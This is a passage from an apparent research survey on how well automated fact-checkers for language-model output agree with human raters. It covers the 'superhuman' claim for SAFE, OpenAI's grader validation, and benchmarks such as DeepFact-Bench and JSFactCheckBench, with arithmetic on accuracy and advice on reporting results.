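The harm ratings clearly improved only the absolute score. For the first type, checking support alone matched the experts' weighted scores slightly better than also using harm ratings, even though those scores included the experts' own harm ratings. The case for weighting is therefore strongest for flagging dangerous passages and weak for ranking passages by how well their sources support them.

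The test can't show that the weights are right. Kartáč and colleagues applied the same formula to the experts' ratings and did not ask them to score whole passages, so a different exponent could match the experts' overall judgment better. The judge models also most often gave a 4 and seldom gave a 5, the top rating, which matters because a 5 carries about 1.7 times the weight of a 4. VetScore rates only the claims an answer contains, so an answer that leaves out a warning about a fatal drug interaction can still get a perfect score.

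## Whether automated checkers rate facts better than people

Most tests of checkers treat people's verdicts as the right answers. In March 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a language model could give better verdicts than people. They ran SAFE, their web-searching checker, on roughly 16,000 claims that people had already labelled. According to VentureBeat, SAFE gave the same verdict as the people 72% of the time. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. It was about 20 times cheaper than using people. Wei and colleagues called its performance "superhuman", and the press repeated the word. Yu (2024), in *Google’s DeepMind unveils ‘superhuman‘ AI fact-checker, ‘SAFE’*, listed better accuracy among the system's benefits.

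### How accurate the figures make SAFE

Suppose every verdict is either "supported" or "not supported", so that exactly one side is right in each disagreement. The two sides disagreed on 28% of the claims. SAFE was right on 76% of those, or 21.3% of all claims, and the people were right on the other 6.7%. If *a* is the share of the agreed verdicts that were correct, then:

- SAFE's accuracy = 0.72*a* + 0.213
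- The people's accuracy = 0.72*a* + 0.067

If all the agreed verdicts were correct, SAFE was 93% accurate and the people were 79% accurate. These are upper limits, because the study examined only disagreements. A person and a checker can easily make the same mistake, for instance by reading the same wrong year in Wikipedia. If a tenth of the agreed verdicts were wrong, the figures would be 86% and 72%.

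Mistakes that SAFE and the human raters share lower both figures equally, so they don't affect SAFE's lead of about 15 points. But that lead is estimated from 100 sampled claims, about 2% of the disagreements. If the sample was random, the 95% interval for SAFE's share of correct verdicts in the disagreements runs from roughly 67% to 83%, which puts its lead between 9 and 19 points.

The arithmetic therefore supports the ranking, but not the impression of near-perfect accuracy. The task people were given is a bigger problem.

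### Who the people were

The human labels came from the FActScore study. Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, for $15 to $25 an hour. One group corrected InstructGPT's lists of claims, and another group, who listed fact-checking as their expertise, labelled the claims. Every worker took a two-hour qualification test. To save time, each task covered three biographies of the same person, one from each model.

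The work was still quick. At those hourly rates, the $4 spent on each biography would pay for 10 to 16 minutes of work. Each biography had about 34 claims on average, which leaves 17 to 28 seconds per claim, or less if some of the money went on fees or on correcting the lists. This is enough time to confirm a birth year in an article that is already open, but not to look far for a missing detail.

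The freelancers were told to check each claim against the English Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the whole web with Google, so they could disagree and both be right. Hibo Wardere's memoir, for example, is listed on Google Books but wasn't mentioned on Wikipedia, so for a claim about it, "not supported" was the right rating for a freelancer and "supported" was the right rating for SAFE. Anyone who settled such a disagreement by searching the web would mark the freelancer wrong for following instructions.

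#### How much of the disagreement this explains

Gaps in Wikipedia probably account for only a small part of the disagreement. Min and colleagues looked up 30 unsupported claims and found support elsewhere on the web for three. About 27% of the labels in the data were "not supported". If a tenth of those claims had support elsewhere, that would explain less than 3 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. If the true share were a quarter, it would still explain only about 7 points.

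The "irrelevant" label could matter more. Freelancers gave it to about 14% of the claims, which they then didn't have to check. In the biography of John Estes, for example, they marked "William Estes is an actor" as irrelevant, although it is true. SAFE has its own relevance filter, but it excludes a different set of claims. Whenever SAFE found support for a claim the freelancers had marked irrelevant, the two would have disagreed even if neither had misread any evidence. This could explain at most half of the disagreement.

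The freelancers also made real mistakes. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that the freelancers had labeled "not supported" and found that three of the labels were wrong. One of the mislabeled claims was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which is confirmed in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in its article on Arbore. A web search for the claim is more likely to find such a passage than a person who reads only the subject's article.

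One more calculation helps to separate carelessness from the difference in instructions. If two raters with accuracies *a* and *b* give yes-or-no labels and make mistakes independently, the share *g* of claims on which they agree satisfies:

2g − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

When two freelancers labelled the same claims, they agreed 91% of the time, so each would have been about 95% accurate at the task they were given. In the comparison with SAFE, the same labels were rated at most 79% accurate. Some of that gap may come from mistakes both freelancers made, such as overlooking the *Românul* article, but much of it probably arises because their labels were judged against a different question from the one they were asked.

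Some of the agreement could also be due to chance. About 59% of the claims had the label "supported", so two raters who each gave that label to a random 59% of claims would agree about 52% of the time. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.8 for two freelancers and 0.4 for SAFE and a freelancer.

The cost advantage also varies. A checker twenty times cheaper than $4 per biography would cost 20 cents, but Zhao and colleagues later measured SAFE's cost at 49 cents per answer, only about eight times cheaper. Their own checker, BAFE, cost 7 cents, nearly 60 times cheaper.

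### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims about AI, objected to the word "superhuman". VentureBeat reported that he suggested it might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. Those programs could beat most casual players but not the world's best. VentureBeat agreed that SAFE needed a test against expert fact-checkers, and asked for details of the workers' qualifications, pay and procedure.

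The best reply is that Min and colleagues had published many of those details a year earlier, and the details don't describe a typical crowd worker. The labellers claimed relevant expertise and had passed a test. However, listing fact-checking as a skill on a freelance site isn't the same as having done it for a newspaper, and 28 seconds per claim is too little time for professional fact-checking. The reply addresses the "underpaid crowd worker" objection, but SAFE still hasn't beaten a professional fact-checker.

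Another reply is that, in practice, hardly anyone would pay professional fact-checkers to label 16,000 claims for a benchmark, so an automated checker would replace freelancers. SAFE is useful as a cheaper substitute for their labour, but "superhuman" is a strange way to describe that.

Marcus's objection also doesn't address the more serious flaw, which is that the raters were told to use only the English Wikipedia. A professional given the same instruction would have rejected the claim about Wardere's memoir too, so better raters alone wouldn't have made the comparison fair.

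#### Crowd workers and more careful raters

The choice of rater does matter. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared 13 language models with two kinds of people. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. Each text had a yes-or-no question, such as whether it was about fiscal policy or an example of negative campaigning. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science or public policy, labelled every text without discussing them, as did the models. They also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts from one study.

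The table shows agreement on a scale like kappa's. The seven tasks on which the students agreed most are in one column, and the other seven are in the next:

| | Tasks with higher agreement | Tasks with lower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Between students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Between models and students | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges leave out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse. On both sets of tasks, crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. So a model can be clearly better than crowd workers but only as good as attentive people, which is roughly what Marcus suspected about SAFE.

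This is indirect evidence, because nobody had to look anything up to answer the questions. The students also had no training or practice on the tasks, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. Nakamura and colleagues say that their results don't show how models compare with trained expert coders.

Their other main finding, that models and people had trouble with the same texts, is more useful for interpreting SAFE's disagreements. On the tasks with higher agreement, the models matched one student's label 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but only 66% of the time when they didn't. Unclear instructions were part of the cause. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one task, agreement between the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

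The FActScore data contain many claims like this. Two freelancers disagreed about "Chadwick Boseman was a producer", because he isn't known as one but did produce a music video. Others disagreed about whether a building was the first in Edmonton with an environmental certificate called LEED, because Wikipedia only says it was the first to achieve LEED Gold. If SAFE and a freelancer disagree about one of these claims, either verdict is defensible, but a tally of who was right counts the difference in interpretation as an error by one of them.

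### When people can search the web too

When Zhao and colleagues tested BAFE, they removed the most obvious unfairness by letting their three annotators search the whole web. The annotators judged 786 claims independently, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77. BAFE matched their majority verdict on 89% of the claims, SAFE on 84% and FActScore on 70%. SAFE had matched the freelancers much less often (72%). The biographies were different, and the model inside SAFE may have been too, so we can't attribute the whole gain to web access. But we would expect such a gain if many of the earlier disagreements came from the instructions.

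This test shows no sign of superhuman performance. If between 70% and 90% of the claims had support, a kappa of 0.77 means that any two annotators agreed on about 90% to 96% of them. SAFE fell well short of that rate. BAFE came close, but it was compared with a majority vote, which is easier to match than a single annotator because voting removes some individual mistakes. Replacing one of the three annotators with BAFE would probably have made the labels for these claims slightly worse.

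If SAFE had also been 84% accurate in the 2024 comparison, roughly 12% of the verdicts on which it agreed with the freelancers would have been wrong, and those mistakes could have gone undetected.

BAFE's 38-claim lead over SAFE warrants some caution because Zhao and colleagues were testing their own checker. Claims from the same biography also tend to succeed or fail together, so the 786 claims carry less information than 786 independent claims would.

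#### When people agree less

Automated checking looks much better in another test, from *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026). Two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the FActScore dataset and agreed with each other on 73.0% of them. Labels from OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano matched one student's on 76.5% of the claims and the other's on 77.0%. The paper concludes that the model performs on par with an individual person.

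The formula for independent mistakes favors the model even more, giving an accuracy of about 89% for the model and 84% for each student when applied to all three pairs. But the model's advantage in agreement was only seven or eight claims out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. The mistakes also may not be independent, since some claims are difficult for everyone.

The two students agreed with each other on only 73% of claims, whereas Min and colleagues' freelancers agreed on 91% of the claims they both labelled from the same dataset. The raters and their instructions must therefore make a big difference, and matching a person is an easy standard to meet when people disagree this often. A checker that matched these two students might still be much worse than one of Zhao and colleagues' annotators.

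#### When nobody has to search

The video audit by Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello comes closest to testing judgment on its own. They wanted to know whether a cited YouTube video supported a claim, so the evidence was fixed in advance. Two annotators first labelled 49 claims in common and agreed on 87.8%. After that, they worked on separate samples, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello compared three models with each of them:

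| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotator 1 (102 claims) | 90.2% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Agreement with annotator 2 (101 claims) | 95.0% | 94.1% | 90.1% |

These figures are in the same range as the agreement between the two people. The human figure is based on 49 shared claims and could be several points higher or lower, so the table doesn't show that either people or the checkers did better. The samples are also harder than the full set, because Gemini had rejected half the claims in each sample but only a minority of the claims in the full set.

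The second annotator found 46 unsupported claims. Gemini missed none of them, GPT-5.2 missed one and Grok missed seven. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think the model applied the rule against overstated claims more strictly in borderline cases. Grok instead accepted 14 claims that the first annotator rejected. When annotators and models all have the evidence, much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about how strict to be, which more accurate reading won't settle.

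### How OpenAI tested its graders

Companies that develop language models also use checkers to measure how often their models make things up. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety-testing document released with that model, gives the most direct account of testing such a checker against people. OpenAI used prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access extracted the claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors.

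To validate the grader, people independently judged the claims it had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

This is the same argument as the one for SAFE, with fewer numbers. The card omits how many claims people judged, who those people were, and how often the grader was right when it disagreed with them. If it was right three quarters of the time, as SAFE was, the upper limits on accuracy would be about 94% for the grader and 81% for the people. A grader also has to avoid false alarms, and one that rejects claims too readily will catch more real errors but raise more false alarms.

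The inspection method could also have favored the grader. A grader that has browsed the web can offer an explanation with links, while a human label may be a single word, so an inspector who saw both might side with the grader because its case was easier to follow. Hiding which verdict came from whom would remove that advantage, but the card doesn't mention doing so. The design also couldn't reveal errors that the grader never extracted as claims, since people judged only the claims on its list.

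OpenAI used a second grader, its earlier model o3, for prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, the prompt set that Wei and colleagues made for SAFE. The grader listed the claims in an answer that were relevant to the prompt, then checked them with its browsing tool in groups of ten, marking each claim true, false or unsure. The 75% figure doesn't apply to this grader, and the card's section on hallucinations doesn't compare it with people. A comparison would be useful because checking claims in groups can make a grader more lenient, as it did with DeepFact-Eval, the agent that checks research reports.

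#### Later system cards

The cards for later models contain less about the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) again describes a grading model with web access and adds a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Neither card's section on hallucinations reports how often people agreed with the grader.

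The 2025 validation isn't enough for newer models, because a checker's error rates change with the model that wrote the text. A checker that was accurate enough for GPT-5 may not be accurate enough for its successors. If a checker is slightly stricter with one of two models, that alone could produce a 3% difference between them.

Outside researchers have complained about this kind of gap. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) cites Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, who point out that the system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI carried out its evaluations.

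It is also hard to decide whom to compare the grader with on the medical, legal and financial prompts. Agreement with a layperson with a search engine would mean little for a question about drug interactions. Specialists are the obvious choice, but even PhD-level ones make many mistakes when they check research reports without help.

### Better than whom, and at what

It helps to put the agreement between people next to the agreement between people and a checker:

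| Test | Between people | Between checker and people |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE and the FActScore freelancers | 91% | 72% |
| Zhao and colleagues, full web access | About 90% to 96% (estimated from kappa) | SAFE 84%, BAFE 89% (with the majority) |
| Graduate students and gpt-5-nano | 73% | 76.5% and 77% |
| Video citations | 87.8% | 80.4% to 95.0% |

Automated checkers match people where people agree least with each other, or where the evidence is already supplied. People do better where they agree strongly and the evidence has to be found. The checkers in those two tests ran on older models, though, and a current model might close the gap.

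The claim that checkers beat people is most believable when the people are freelancers working fast from a single source. SAFE's lead over them is too large to be explained by sampling error, though part of it may come from the instructions. There is no good evidence here that a checker beats careful people who can search the web and take their time. None of these tests included professional fact-checkers, so Marcus's question is still open.

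Accuracy depends as much on the kind of claim as on the rater. Dates, names and places suit machines best, because they have definite answers and checking dozens of them is tedious. A person checking the thirtieth claim in a biography will be tempted to skip a search, while SAFE runs five searches for every claim. But SAFE also mistook a film's 50 nominations of all kinds for Academy Award nominations, and most people familiar with the Oscars would probably have found that number suspicious. For claims such as "Boseman was a producer", neither people nor machines can be more accurate until someone decides what counts as a producer.

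A fair test wouldn't be very expensive. People and the checker would judge the same claims under the same written rules, with access to the same sources. Someone else would settle a sample of the disagreements without knowing which verdicts came from people and which from the checker, and would also recheck a sample of the agreements. The SAFE comparison didn't recheck agreements, so it shows only that SAFE's accuracy was somewhere below 93%. If a recheck of 100 agreed verdicts had found five wrong, the estimate would have been about 90%, give or take three or four points.

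A checker can be worth using even if it doesn't outperform people in such a test. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label every text and sending people the ones on which the models disagree, since those tend to need a decision about the rules. They also have people label a small random sample. That sample is essential for fact-checking because several models can read the same wrong web page and agree on the wrong answer.

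## Benchmarks that test the checkers

Testing a checker requires claims with known verdicts. Collecting these is slow and expensive, so most researchers use a meta-evaluation benchmark, a published set of claims or answers that already have labels. Some benchmarks supply a document with each claim and test only the checker's verdict. Others supply a claim or a whole answer and leave the checker to find the evidence.

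| Benchmark | Origin of the text | Unit labelled | Labels used in scoring | Size | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | Summaries and answers by language models, some sentences by people | Usually a sentence, paired with a document | Supported or not | About 13,000 claims in its original ten datasets | The verifier can compare a claim with a given document |
| Factcheck-Bench | ChatGPT answers | Claim | Supported or not | 678 claims | The checker can find and judge evidence on general claims |
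| FELM | ChatGPT answers in several fields | Segment of an answer | Factual or not | 532 segments in its world-knowledge part | The checker can find errors in general answers |
| BingChat | Long answers by Microsoft Copilot | Whole answer | Factual or not | About 28 claims per answer, as VeriScore splits them | The checker can reach one verdict on a long text |
| DeepFact-Bench | Reports by deep research agents | Sentence, with its report | Supported or not | 944 sentences | The checker can find and read specialist literature |
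| JSFactCheckBench | Japanese answers by 11 models | Claim | Supported, refuted, not enough information | 1,913 claims | The verifier can judge claims as of a set date, from approved sources |

### Supplied evidence or a search

LLM-AggreFact, which the MiniCheck researchers assembled from existing datasets, now combines 11 of them. Its contents include summaries of news and dialogues, chatbot answers, and sentences that people wrote for Wikipedia (Godbole and Jia, 2025, *Verify with Caution*). Human annotators labelled every claim by comparing it with a document. Each verifier receives the same document, so search quality doesn't affect its score.

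The average score can be a poor guide to how well a checker does on any one kind of text. MiniCheck, for example, scored close to chance on ExpertQA. Most of the claims are single sentences, but one dataset has labels only for whole summaries, which average 3.2 sentences.

Claims from the same benchmark can be used in both kinds of test. LLM-AggreFact includes claims from Factcheck-Bench together with their evidence, while Huang and colleagues gave Factcheck-Bench claims to their agent, DeepFact-Eval, and had it search for evidence itself. A low score in the second kind of test doesn't show whether the search or the verdict went wrong.

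Results on benchmarks with one label per answer are especially hard to interpret, because a checker may judge most of the claims correctly and still mislabel the whole answer. FELM has labels for segments, but Magomere and colleagues used it to test verdicts on whole answers. Balanced accuracy was 53.9% with FActScore's splitting method and 59.6% with VeriScore's, somewhat better than the near-chance results on the Copilot answers in BingChat. These scores are weak evidence of how well the same checkers would estimate the share of true claims in an answer.

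### DeepFact-Bench

DeepFact-Bench consists of 944 sentences from 20 research reports in six fields. The development set has 323 sentences from five computer science reports, and the test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports in the other fields. Each sentence comes with the full report, a verdict and a written reason for it.

The annotators were PhD-level specialists. Each proposed six research questions in an area where they had published, and deep research agents wrote reports on those questions. The specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking and labelled about 40 sentences in each, chosen because a mistake would matter or seemed likely. The labels then went through three rounds of auditing. The project took more than 400 hours of expert work.

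The test set also contains 120 sentences that the researchers altered to make them wrong. Of the other 501 sentences, 27% lack support, so about 60% of the whole set is supported. A program that always answered "supported" would be about 60% accurate.

Huang and colleagues ran all the checkers below with GPT-4.1. Factcheck-GPT is the checker published with Factcheck-Bench, and GPT-Researcher is a deep research agent, which Huang's team adapted for checking. Precision here is the share of accepted sentences that are supported, and recall is the share of supported sentences that the checker accepts. The last column is calculated from the other three.

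| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Unsupported sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | About 77% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | About 61% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | About 80% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | About 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | About 22% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | About 75% |

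The first four checkers rely on search snippets, and none was more accurate than always answering "supported". Out of every 100 test sentences, about 61 are supported. SAFE would accept roughly 33 sentences, 25 of them correctly, so its precision is high. But it would also reject 36 supported sentences, so its recall is low.

Snippets cause this pattern because they rarely contain the detail needed to verify a technical claim, such as the drag figure in Maria Lund's study of ice ridges. Without that detail, the checker rejects the sentence even if it is true. It accepts a sentence mainly when a snippet repeats the claim almost word for word, and then it is usually right. Labelling whole sentences probably lowers recall further, since a sentence counts as supported only if every part of it is supported.

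GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake and accepts nearly every sentence on the right topic. Its accuracy is 13 points higher than SAFE's, but both have a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Most of its lead comes from accepting so many sentences in a test set where most are supported. A larger search budget raised its cost from $0.18 to $0.28 per sentence and lowered its accuracy slightly, to 68.3%.

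The errors greatly affect factual precision, the share of claims that a checker accepts. The true figure for this test set is about 61%. The published results imply that SAFE would give 33%, VeriScore 32%, GPT-Researcher 91% and DeepFact-Eval 64%.

The comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because Huang and colleagues built both the agent and the benchmark, and because specialists in two of the auditing rounds could change a label when DeepFact-Eval gave a convincing reason. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can bias a benchmark towards the checker involved. However, the agent also matched 82.0% of the labels in Factcheck-Bench and 84.6% of those in SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, before any audit of the disagreements. It had no part in making those labels, so the auditing probably does not fully explain its accuracy on DeepFact-Bench.

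### JSFactCheckBench

An annotator's label for a claim can depend on when they searched and which pages they trusted. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built JSFactCheckBench to make these conditions explicit. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media and collected two answers to each from a pool of 11 language models. A small Llama model split the answers into claims.

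For each claim, software ran a search and kept up to ten pages from 1,397 approved domains. The approved list covers government, universities, companies, news organisations and sites that Japanese Wikipedia often cites. It excludes two fact-checking sites because their articles might reveal the verdict. Three professional annotators then read the same pages and recorded the passage behind each judgment, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim.

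When one annotator found evidence and the others found none, the final label was based on that evidence. This rule is sensible because people searching for evidence often overlook a passage. Of the 1,913 claims, 48.6% were supported, 13.1% were refuted and 29.2% had too little evidence either way. The other 9.1% were opinions or other statements that could not be checked, and are excluded from the tests.

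Every label also has a date, which is available to the verifier. The date matters because the answers to 46% of the questions can change, for example when a company revises its policy.

#### Central and supplementary claims

The annotators also marked how important each claim was to the question. If someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, "calling an ambulance is generally free" is central, "treatment at the hospital may incur a fee" is supplementary, and "fire engines in Japan are red" is irrelevant. The annotators marked only a quarter of all the claims as central.

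Niwa and colleagues tested six models as verifiers, giving each one the claim and text from the page that the annotators had relied on:

| Model | Accuracy on central claims | Accuracy on supplementary claims | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 56.3% | 68.7% | 12.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 64.8% | 72.5% | 7.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | 67.0% | 77.0% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 69.7% | 75.4% | 5.7 |
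| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 74.7% | 4.0 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 71.0% | 74.6% | 3.6 |

All six models did worse on the central claims, but the gap was statistically significant only for the three with the largest gaps. The models judged the same claims, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be. The two groups of claims had almost the same mix of labels, so the label mix does not explain the gap. Central claims may be harder here because they answer questions about misleading rumours, while supplementary claims often give background. If so, the gap could be smaller for ordinary questions.

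The best-performing model depends on whether all claims are scored or only the central ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy over all claims, 74.6%, but three other models were more accurate on the central ones. Someone who wants to know whether the main answer is right might therefore choose a different verifier from someone who wants to score every detail.

#### Changing only the evidence

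Because the benchmark includes both the deciding passage and the other pages the annotators saw, Niwa and colleagues could make the task harder in steps. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones:

| Evidence given | Llama-3.1-Swallow | LLM-jp-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.485 | 0.549 |
| The passage the annotators quoted | 0.691 | 0.752 | 0.770 |
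| Up to 6,000 characters of that page | 0.569 | 0.670 | 0.701 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.458 | 0.624 | 0.700 |

With the quoted passage, all six models scored within 0.08 of one another. With extracts from up to ten pages, the range grew to 0.25. A benchmark that supplies only the right passage can therefore make a weak verifier look nearly as good as a strong one. Even the test in the last row is easier than real checking, because the extracts include the passage the annotators used.

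Adding the original question and answer made the four open models much worse at checking claims. LLM-jp-4 had a macro-F1 of 0.741 when given the claim, its date and the quoted passage. Adding the question and answer lowered that score to 0.370 and raised the share of claims the model labelled "supported" from 54% to 93%. The model was instructed to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to, but it seems to have treated the answer as evidence. Scores for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 fell much less. Checkers that show the verifier the surrounding answer need to be tested with that answer included.

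Stating the date had smaller and less consistent effects. It changed macro-F1 by at most 0.063, and the change was significant for only three of the models. Because the date is fixed, the labels will gradually become outdated, so a test run years later must still give the verifier the original date.

### Results that change from one benchmark to the next

A system that scores well on one benchmark often doesn't score well on another. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* compares systems on four sets of claims, from political statements to social media posts about the climate. None of the claims come from AI answers, but checking them involves the same problems of search and judgment. SANCTUARY, a leading system from a 2025 competition, had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on biomedical claims and 0.31 on the climate posts.

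A much simpler program scored 0.59 on those posts using only the words in the claim and no evidence, so the labels must have been partly predictable from the wording. A model may also have memorized the answer. The AVeriTeC claims come from fact-checking websites. In the paper's test of repeated searching, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judged 87.3% of them correctly with the evidence supplied and 81.0% without any, so most of its correct verdicts didn't require the evidence.

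The hardest label was "conflicting evidence", which two of the datasets use. The paper gives F1 scores of 0.00 to 0.20 for this label, although its detailed results include one of 0.22. Random guessing scored about 0.14 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other, so the best systems were only a little better than chance. This is partly because the label covers both contradictory sources and claims that use true evidence selectively. A checker that reports conflicting evidence as a separate result needs to be tested separately on that label.

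Small differences between systems may come from mistakes in the labels. Two language models reviewed 40 apparent errors, and both attributed 38% of them to wrong labels or debatable cases. The paper concludes that gaps below about five accuracy points may be noise. This is a rough rule, since the sample was small and the reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.55). A smaller lead may still be real if it appears on several benchmarks, but a three-point lead on one benchmark is weak evidence.

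### Whether accuracy on claims leads to the right ranking

Checkers are often used to compare the models that write answers, so it matters whether a verifier that judges single claims well also ranks those models correctly. Godbole and Jia tested this with LLM-AggreFact. The table compares five verifiers' average balanced accuracy with how well they ranked systems on the six datasets that had enough systems to compare. Kendall's tau measures how closely each ranking matches the one from human labels. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

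| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.9% | 0.84 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 76.7% | 0.67 |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 73.3% | 0.69 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 72.8% | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.2% | 0.80 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least accurate verifier on single claims but the second best at ranking systems. The two most accurate verifiers were almost tied on claims, but one ranked the systems clearly better. Six systems form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.67 means that two or three pairs were in the wrong order, and 0.84 means about one was. Some of the systems were nearly equal, so it was easy to put them in the wrong order.

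Godbole and Jia checked whether verifiers found the same statistically significant differences between models as human labels did. GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of pairs of models wrong on average, and Bespoke-MiniCheck got 20% wrong. These verifiers missed real differences or found ones that the human labels didn't show. None reversed a significant difference, so they are safer for detecting a large gap between models than for ranking similar ones.

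Balanced accuracy can hide such problems because it combines two kinds of mistake: rejecting supported claims and accepting unsupported ones. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck's rates were roughly the reverse. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%, but GPT-4 Turbo would report a much lower error rate in the answers it checked.

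The difference was just as clear on a set of dialogue summaries, where GPT-4 Turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck had almost equal balanced accuracies. According to the human labels, 19.2% of one system's claims lacked support, but the estimate was 6.3% with GPT-4 Turbo and 31.4% with MiniCheck. The human labels showed no significant difference between any two systems in this set, while GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed significant differences in five of the 15 pairs.

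The verifiers tended to accept false claims that reused the document's wording and reject true ones that paraphrased it. A model that copies its sources' wording could therefore rank above an equally accurate one that uses its own words.

#### Correcting the estimates

Some verifiers give each claim a score and count it as supported if the score passes a threshold. Godbole and Jia tried to improve Bespoke-MiniCheck's error-rate estimates by adjusting this threshold on labelled claims from one system and then applying it to five other systems. The estimates improved on all four datasets when they chose the threshold that gave the right overall error rate, but got worse on all four when they chose the one with the best balanced accuracy. On one dataset, the first method reduced the average error in the estimates from 14.4 points to 3.4.

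Correcting the estimates with the verifier's known error rates, as in the Rogan and Gladen formula, improved them on one dataset and made them worse on three. The correction did especially badly when the labelled claims came from the most accurate system, because too few of those claims were unsupported to measure how often the verifier wrongly accepted unsupported claims.

### Choosing a benchmark and reporting the results

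The best benchmark depends on what the checker will do:

- **Checking summaries or answers against a given document.** LLM-AggreFact is suitable, but the dataset most like the intended text matters more than the average.
- **Checking general answers with a web search.** Factcheck-Bench and FELM cover this task. Their answers come from older models, so a labelled sample from a current model should accompany them.
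- **Accepting or rejecting a whole answer.** BingChat tests this directly with long answers.
- **Checking research reports.** DeepFact-Bench is the closest match, and the results should include the cost per sentence.
- **Checking claims that change over time.** JSFactCheckBench has the right design. For languages other than Japanese, someone would have to build a similar set with local sources. At $7.50 per claim, 500 claims would cost $3,750.
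- **Comparing models.** None of these benchmarks is enough. The test needs human labels on answers from the models under comparison, because a verifier can be stricter with one model than with another.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a checker, because it depends on the mix of supported and unsupported claims in the benchmark. If the 120 altered sentences were removed from DeepFact-Bench and GPT-Researcher kept the same error rates on supported and unsupported sentences, its accuracy would rise from 69% to about 78%. Researchers should report the share of supported claims the checker accepts, the share of unsupported claims it rejects, and the number of claims of each kind. Readers can then work out precision, recall and accuracy for a different mix. If there are more than two labels, researchers should report F1 for each one.

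To interpret a verifier's score, it helps to compare it with the scores of a program that always gives the most common label and of the same verifier without evidence. If the checker searches for evidence, running it again with the correct evidence supplied shows how much accuracy it loses because of the search. In the cross-benchmark study, supplying the correct evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points.

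A test that compares models should also report the difference between the checker's score and the human score for each model. If a checker overrates one model by ten points and underrates another by the same amount, the two errors cancel out in the average.

Every result needs a margin of error. For an accuracy *a* measured on *n* independent claims, the 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). At 80% accuracy, the margin is about eight points for 100 claims and 2.5 points for 1,000. Claims from the same answer aren't independent, so the real margin is usually wider. Niwa and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole questions, with all their claims, instead of single claims. DeepFact-Bench needs a similar adjustment because its 621 test sentences come from only 15 reports.

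## Wrong and ambiguous labels in those benchmarks

A benchmark scores a checker by comparing its verdicts with labels that people gave, and people make mistakes. If 7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect checker will score 93%. A checker can also lose points for a defensible verdict when a claim could reasonably be labeled either way.

### Rereading the labels that models dispute

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong and ambiguous labels in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example has a statement, a document, and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Eleven of the datasets came from LLM-AggreFact. The other three were SciFact, Hover (claims that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about financial tables and other complex material).

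Checking every example by hand would have taken too long, so they used models to choose which ones to read:

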